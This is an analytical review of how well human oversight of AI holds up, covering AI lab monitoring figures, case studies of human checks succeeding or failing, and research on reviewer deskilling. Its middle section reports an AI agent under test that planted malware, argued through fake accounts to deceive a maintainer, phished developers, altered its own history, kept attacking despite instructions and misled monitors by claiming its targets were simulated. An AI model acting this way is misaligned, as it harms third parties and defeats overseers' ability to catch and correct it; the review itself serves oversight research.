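In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can lose control of their decisions even in what should be the safest arrangement, where AI only gives advice and people make every decision themselves. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

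Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048%, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to mention it. At a rate of 0.076%, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases.

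Some users asked the assistant for complete messages to partners or relatives, apparently sent them word for word, and came back to ask what to send next. A few later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These users had full formal control, since they could have changed any word or sent nothing, but they had mostly stopped using their own judgement. A gradual loss of control would look the same to the people experiencing it.

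The risk was concentrated in personal matters. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The lower figure doesn't show that programmers supervise AI well, because the study counted decisions that involve a person's values, and a programmer who accepted every technical suggestion would normally not have been included.

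Users also gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to conversations overall. A company that trained its models to please users in the short term could therefore encourage dependence without intending to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that poor oversight of agents can similarly become part of the feedback that trains later systems. The risky patterns became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

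They also suggest how such dependence could contribute to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Before AI systems can replace people, people who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it. If the successful teams are those whose members defer to the AI, important work could drift away from human values even though a person approves all of it.

The study shows that this kind of deference exists, but not that it accumulates across a society. The researchers analysed each conversation separately and made no comparison with people who regretted taking advice from friends or horoscopes. They also acknowledge that deferring to a good adviser can be wise.

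### How much people steer AI research

AI companies use their most capable models before anyone else can, including to build the next models. A loss of control could plausibly begin during this internal use. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The other 12% or so apparently needed no human steering or contribution.

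Anthropic published its own figures a month earlier, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the model did most of a task from general instructions while a person only supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

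The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because one counts code changes and the other rates research tasks. Anthropic also relied on Claude to investigate how its staff did each task and on a separate copy of Claude to rate the result. But small errors in the ratings can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The rise also shows how vague a phrase like "under human supervision" is, since it can describe both a researcher who writes most of the code and one who only reads a summary at the end.

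According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, its agents made over a billion decisions in August. An automated system checked actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Another system examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those went to a person.

A person therefore saw roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. Reading so few may be a good use of limited attention if the system ranks the transcripts well, and one alarming transcript could be enough to make the company withdraw a model. But the people who read those 50 can't stop what has already happened, and they depend on automated systems to choose what they see. In a statement of research priorities agreed after a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to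 oversee AI, and that people may struggle to verify that oversight. Anthropic's staff would have to read some of the transcripts ranked near the bottom to find out what the ranking misses.

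## Cases in which a human check stopped or missed a harmful act

Case reports can show whether a particular approval let something harmful through, because someone has established what the machine did and what the person checking it knew at the time. Usage records rarely show this. Some cases, including a nuclear alarm, also involve stakes that no experimenter could create.

### Malicious code in a public project

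In late July 2026, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for open-source software to work on when he noticed hidden malware in an update that another user had proposed to a network scanning program called myNetwork. He posted a public warning. Two users replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong, and he told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. An AI agent controlled both of the accounts that replied. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the agent at the time.

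Demir held firm because he had evidence that did not come from the agent. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. Claude's opinion was not fully independent, since the agent ran on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, but running the code tested it directly. The program's creator then confirmed that the update contained malware and closed the request.

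Neither of them had to hurry. AISI's timeline of the agent's run (reproduced in Willison, 2026) covers 34.5 hours, and nothing forced the creator to decide within that time. A proposed update has no effect until a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) accepts it, so ignoring the request would have been as safe as refusing it.

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes a maintainer who rejected an agent's submission because the project did not accept work from AI agents. The agent publicly accused the maintainer of "ego and insecurity", then apologised the next day. In another case, by one developer's account, an agent submitted a faulty patch to Anaconda, a program that installs Linux, and kept defending it until a maintainer gave in and merged it. The refusal at myNetwork therefore does not prove that maintainers generally withstand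 this kind of pressure.

### Nobody was watching the agent

The people who received the malicious code refused it. AISI's own staff had no part in stopping it, because at first they did not know what the agent was doing.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that staff ran 122 times with agents using seven different models. Staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) involved unsanctioned actions. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent of each other.

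The behaviour began on 25 July. Staff discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour and disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Human approval of each step would hardly have been practical. The runs produced more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take almost 1,800 hours. AISI is instead adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this incident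 and several similar ones at AI companies.

The human check protected the project but did not stop the agent. Digital Health Insights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying to manipulate people until it used up its allowance of tokens, the units of text a model processes. Demir could not switch it off, and he did not know that AISI was running it, or even that it was an AI. A company can withdraw a system after it is first caught only if the company finds out. If an agent made such an attempt on ten projects, each with an independent 90% chance of stopping it, it would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

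### How close this came to a loss of control

The incident is in one respect better evidence about loss of control than any of the experiments on reviewers, because the agent tried to mislead the people who could refuse it. But AISI could shut the agent down within an hour of noticing, so nobody had permanently lost control of it.

Experts also disagree about what the behaviour means. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that people had asked the system to hack and it had hacked. On this view, talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because agents from several developers have chosen routes that nobody authorised. A configuration error in some runs made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits,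 but AISI says this can't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with the right instructions.

The agent may have thought its targets were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by simulating the moment just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

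Yet when the researchers added about four pieces of information and asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person, it said yes more often than not. This is slightly encouraging for human checks, because a reviewer who asked the right question might get a true answer. But with only the information in the original run, the answer would more likely have been false. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a safe substitute for asking, because Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it often did not consider harm at all. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications can make misbehaviour harder for monitors to catch. The same justifications could also mislead a human reviewer, especially one who knows that the agent is supposed to be in a test.

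### A false missile alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow when they indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. His orders were to pass any warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. He could relay the alert to superiors who would decide whether to strike back, or declare it false, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. Petrov correctly declared it false.

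Petrov had minutes at most to check the warning. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), the satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide on a response. Any time he spent checking used up some of those extra minutes.

Petrov had three reasons to doubt the alarm, according to Physics Today: he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five; he distrusted the satellite technology; and ground-based radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual. The radar was weak evidence at first, because it would have taken some minutes to pick up real missiles. So his best evidence was his idea, formed before the alarm, of what an attack would look like.

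This is one of the best examples of a person stopping a potentially irreversible disaster by doubting a machine, but it probably wouldn't transfer well to a misaligned AI system. The satellite system's error was accidental, and it looked implausible to someone who understood nuclear strategy. An AI system trying to provoke a war would have reported hundreds of missiles to make the attack look plausible.

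How much depended on Petrov alone is also uncertain. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that people credit his decision with preventing a mistaken retaliation, but his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. People can also make this kind of mistake without a faulty machine. Three weeks before the false alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and claimed they had thought it was a military plane.

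### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. MIT Technology Review describes a control station where operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, rather than the sky itself. To recognise friendly aircraft, the system sends out a coded signal and waits for the right reply.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the fast-approaching object was an Iraqi missile or a friendly bomber. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed and that the Patriot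 crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent.

The coded reply should have provided evidence independent of the radar. But a friendly aircraft with broken equipment sends no reply, and neither does an enemy missile, so the crew had nothing on their screen to suggest that the computer was wrong. They were formally free to hold fire. If the icon had been right, though, they could have been killed for doing so, whereas a programmer who rejects a safe command loses a few seconds.

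Two more incidents involved mistaken identity. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that on 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing its pilot, and that an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted it. In the second incident, the aircrew avoided being shot down only by firing on their own side's radar.

The Defense Department asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, to investigate. The board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights among dozens of Patriot units, which gave the systems millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

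The board still called Patriot a "substantial success". Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that it shot down nine Iraqi missiles. If that count is complete, 2 of the 11 targets that Patriots shot down (18%) were friendly aircraft. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* describes a similar error in December 2024, when a US Navy ship mistook an American fighter for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely.

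### Reviews that reportedly lasted seconds

Human checks can also fail without the time pressure that the Patriot crew faced. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were using a system called PXDX to reject claims without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. According to Becker's article on the investigation, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

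At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. The patients' files contained independent evidence, but spending five minutes on each denial to check it would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. A former official who helped design the process told ProPublica that the team thought it might be in a legal grey area, and that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

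Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the process to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Two of its members sued, alleging, according to The Hospitalist, that Cigna had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. The review times don't show how many denials were wrong. Some claims may have lacked a valid diagnosis code, and reading the file might not have changed those decisions, but a doctor couldn't know that without opening it.

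PXDX was more than a decade old and far from advanced AI. The case is relevant because the human reviewer had the expertise and authority to disagree but reportedly did little more than sign off.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One described the reviewer's contribution as "a stamp of approval". The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

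If this is accurate, the check could catch women the system had wrongly marked but would pass every wrongly marked man. At an error rate of 10%, the 37,000 people the system reportedly marked would include about 3,700 mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of what the analysts looked at, which the military has not published.

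### The strike on Minab

Even less is certain about the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the American and Israeli war that began on 28 February 2026. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, which helped them strike over 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That average of about one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams could have worked at once and may have chosen some of the targets long before.

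Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) discusses press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

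That last point, even if true, would not explain what went wrong. The officials' explanations imply different failures of the human check. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer checking the target against the same old records would have found no mismatch. If others ignored someone's warning, a person noticed the danger but could not stop the strike. Only in the third explanation did reviewers trust the AI too much. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the strike is poor evidence that any particular one of these failures occurred, or that AI caused the strike.

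### Time, evidence and the freedom to refuse

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence from outside the system | Freedom to refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code, 2026 | A day or more | The code itself, which Demir ran in isolation | Complete, at little cost | Maintainer refused |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Knowledge of what an attack would look like, and later radar | Against orders to pass warnings on | Petrov declared a false alarm |
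| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Nothing that showed a friendly aircraft | Formal, but at possible risk to the crew's lives | Crew fired, killing two |
| Cigna, 2022 | 1.2 seconds on average, reportedly | Patient files, reportedly unopened | Formal | Doctors denied the claims; Cigna disputes the account |
| Israeli targeting, reported in 2024 | About 20 seconds, reportedly | Little beyond the target's sex, reportedly | Unclear | Officers approved strikes; the military disputes the account |
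| Minab, 2026 | Not public | Not public; reportedly outdated | Not public | About 120 children died; the cause is in dispute |

In both cases where the human check worked, the person had information that did not come from the machine. Demir had run the code, and Petrov knew how a nuclear attack would probably begin. The Patriot crew had no such information, and the doctors at Cigna reportedly did not look for any.

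Time seems to matter mainly because it lets people get this evidence. Another minute might have helped the Patriot crew if they had used it to ask someone else about the aircraft. More time would have done little for Cigna's patients if the doctors had still not opened the files. This fits the luggage-screening experiments, in which extra time mostly did not make people better than the machine.

Most of these people had a way to refuse, but their freedom to use it also depended on what would happen if they refused and were wrong. A maintainer who wrongly rejects an update can accept it the next week, but a missile crew that wrongly holds fire may not get a second chance, so it has good reason to fire when in doubt. Companies that deploy agents can put their staff in a position more like the maintainer's by making dangerous actions wait for approval and by not punishing staff for the delay.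 They will find this harder in a war, or in any race where waiting means losing.

These six cases differ in almost every respect, so they can't establish which of the three factors matters most. But advanced AI could easily make all three worse, because it acts quickly, often supplies the evidence people would use to judge it, and will make refusals expensive for a company that depends on it.

### Why the cases cannot give a detection rate

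The human check succeeded in two of the table's six cases. This 33% is not a meaningful detection rate, because whether a case becomes public depends a lot on whether the check worked.

Public cases can make an effective human check look ineffective if misses are more likely than catches to become public. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harmful acts, but only 1% of catches and 50% of misses become public. Catches will then make up only about 15% of public cases. More generally, if reviewers catch a share d of harmful acts, and catches and misses become public with probabilities a and b, the share of public cases that are catches is d·a/(d·a+(1−d)·b).

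Successful checks are probably recorded less often than failures, which are more obvious. The Tornado's destruction led to official investigations, but nobody investigates when a crew correctly holds fire. Successes can also go unrecognised. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI, whose network monitoring had exposed the agent, contacted him. Otherwise, the best recent example of people stopping a deceptive AI agent would have looked like an ordinary rejected update.

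Public cases can also overstate how often human checks work, because a successfully concealed act leaves nothing to investigate. If reviewers caught only 10% of harmful acts, but half of the catches and 1% of the misses became public, catches would make up 85% of the public cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a miss that went unnoticed for months. In January 2026, an early version of one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test. The company's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, and staff found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for outside evaluators.

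More thorough records would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. AISI is searching about 40,000 of its earlier test runs for similar behaviour. These efforts should uncover more misses, but a longer list won't show how many harmful acts people had a chance to stop. Experiments with planted errors, such as Anthropic's, remain the better source for that.

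## Studies of skill loss among the people who check AI

Demir knew how to run suspicious code safely, and Petrov knew roughly how a nuclear attack would begin. Both had learned this before they needed it. Human checks will keep working only if reviewers still have such knowledge as machines take over more of the work through which people learn it.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches gets no practice at running the process, and handling a failure takes more skill than normal running. A more reliable machine therefore leaves its operator less prepared for the rare failure, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may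 need the greatest investment in training. Strauch, in a later paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*, considers these problems still unresolved.

Skills and knowledge fade without use, so an experienced operator who has watched a machine for years may no longer be skilled at running it. Newcomers may never acquire the skill, because people learn to control a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The term "deskilling" covers both problems, though *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses "never-skilling" for the second.

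An operator can also keep the skill but lose track of the situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Neither does a programmer who wakes up to an urgent question from an agent that has worked all night. More programming practice would not help the programmer much in catching up on the agent's work.

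### Which skills airline pilots kept

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, switching off different parts of the automation and recording the pilots' mistakes. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots could still fly by hand. When they flew the arrival phase without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to steer, they went off course in only one of 48 attempts, although just two of them ever practised flying that way.

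The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight and deciding what to do next. None practised navigating without the flight computer. When they had to, only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases but identified the fault in only about 37. When an altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. These pilots found it harder to understand a problem and respond in time than to notice it.

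The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight about 20% of the time when the flight computer navigated, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the mental skills if they actively follow what the computer does, but this is only a reasonable guess because it rests on a correlation among 16 people.

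The experiment had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, so some of them may never have been much better. In an older study that Casner and colleagues discuss, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) established a baseline by training pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Reviewing an AI agent's work depends almost entirely on mental skills.

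### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it on some days but not others.

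The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). If the patients in the two periods were alike, then in about one of every 17 patients, doctors found no adenomas when they would previously have found at least one.

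Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less common, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more common. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors were also busier after AI arrived. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies (with and without AI), compared with 795 before, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed them to see other patients. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which chance alone would tend to produce.

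The study's results with AI raise a similar doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance. But if AI helps doctors find adenomas, as randomised trials suggest, something may have reduced detection whether or not they used it. That could have been a change in patients or workload as easily as a loss of skill.

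Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the machine's markings and searched less actively when there were none, rather than lost their skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI. The doctors in this study are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months, since they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI.

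A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Adjusted for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

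Pedersen and colleagues think the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. But people who check AI will keep working with it, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian trial left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in the Polish study the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall. Both results would make sense if doctors had become worse only at finding small growths. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its results for experienced doctors, before adjustment for patient differences, are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were presumably still improving with practice, which could hide a loss.

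Two other studies point away from deskilling. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that detection without AI held up for three years after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI performed better later, but six doctors are too few to settle much. In October 2026, Sánchez reviewed clinical reasoning more broadly and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

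### Programmers who learn with AI

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

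The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 65% to 67% (the published figures differ slightly). The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The result goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work.

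How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
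| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning. But the table suggests that people can use AI and still learn if they make an effort to understand its work. That effort added little time here, since people who asked only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

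The trial measured understanding after about an hour, and everyone was told to finish as fast as they could. Programmers who use a library for months might catch up. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the trial's chatbot did, because an agent that does the whole task requires even less thought.

Two other questions are whether the effect appears outside programming and whether it lasts. In a logic puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Making help cheaper led them to ask for it more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill. There was no such link among users who had reached elite contests, where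 AI is banned. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because people who learn quickly may use AI differently or be more likely to reach those contests.

Skill matters for checking AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved more than half of the silent defects. If AI kept a generation of programmers at the level of the study's beginners, they would resolve about one in six.

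### Where future reviewers will come from

People usually become experts by doing junior work first. If agents take over that work, companies may hire fewer juniors, and students may avoid subjects such as computer science that no longer seem to lead to a job. This could leave fewer people able to check AI, but that is an inference, because none of these studies followed juniors into jobs as reviewers.

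If a profession hired fewer juniors, a shortage of good reviewers would appear slowly. Suppose people become good reviewers after ten years in the profession and retire after 40 years. If the profession halves its hiring of juniors, the number of good reviewers stays the same for ten years and is only 17% lower after 20. A company looking at its current staff would not notice the shortage for a long time, and would then need another ten years to train replacements.

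The fall in numbers might also matter less than it seems. The people who still enter the profession may be the most able or the most interested, and AI could help teach them. Companies could need fewer reviewers if automated checks took over much of the work, although someone would still have to check the automated checks. A shortage of juniors would develop slowly compared with the growth in AI's output, so there would probably be too much for reviewers to read long before the shortage reduced their numbers.

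The quality of new reviewers is a more immediate concern, because every newcomer now learns with AI available. Even if a company hires as many juniors as before, it could end up with few good reviewers if the juniors mostly delegate their work to AI. A company that hires half as many could still teach them well.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi combine many of these concerns in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who hand work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build knowledge. As the agent needs less help, these people also stop following what it does, and then approve its work with less thought. If developers train later systems on those approvals, the systems may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage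 careful review further.

This is plausible, but the paper argues for it without reporting new measurements. Much of its evidence is about people who use AI to do a task rather than to check its work. For example, it cites a study in which people who wrote essays with AI had weaker connectivity between brain regions, but less brain activity during an easier task does not show that anyone has lost a skill.

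Reviewing work may affect people's skills differently from simply doing less of it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the best scores went to the two programmers who had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood the code. Two people are too few to prove this, but it is reasonable to expect that careful review teaches people something. People who approve work without examining it probably do lose skill, while people who examine it closely are much less likely to. Rubber-stamping therefore lets harmful acts through and also leaves the reviewer less able to catch later ones.

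Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge the page it finds, while someone supervising an agent has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. This last point is especially strong, since many programmers gave agents only short tasks in 2025 and some now let them work all night.

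### Can new skills replace the old ones?

Another reply is that people may lose skills they no longer need and gain more useful ones. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter about the Polish study. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths might put more effort into exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths it finds. They think this shift is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

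Reviewers can't give up the skill of recognising an AI's errors, because they are there for the cases in which it is wrong. Some other tools do let people shift their effort from one skill to another with little harm. For example, few people regret that accountants are slower at long division.

People may develop a skill of checking AI that doesn't depend on being able to do the work themselves, but there is little sign so far that they acquire it just by using AI. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers improved after learning how their earlier solutions had performed, but experience with agents alone made no measurable difference. Bainbridge had argued that operators' knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Reviewers rarely get feedback about a harmful act they missed.

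Planted errors could help the people who check AI keep their skills. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often, because its operators would stop trusting it. That is a real problem in a factory, where distrustful operators might do everything themselves. It seems less serious for people whose job is to check an AI system, as long as they learn afterwards which errors were planted.

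### Practice without AI

The most common proposal is for people to keep doing some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice in a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues want doctors to work for periods with AI switched off, and hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend regular exercises and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that institutions should require such practice rather than rely on individuals' good intentions.

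Most companies should be able to tolerate the lost output. If AI makes a programmer five times as productive, working without it one day a week reduces the week's output by 16%. The loss can never exceed 20%, however productive AI makes the other four days. But a company in a close race might not accept even a loss of that size.

The evidence that practice prevents skill loss is weaker than its popularity suggests. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills with very little practice, which shows that people can retain some well-learned skills this way. But pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments handled the three faults no better than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that the pilots' training covered only a few familiar failures. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, which is far more practice than anyone proposes, and their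 detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, that much practice did not prevent it.

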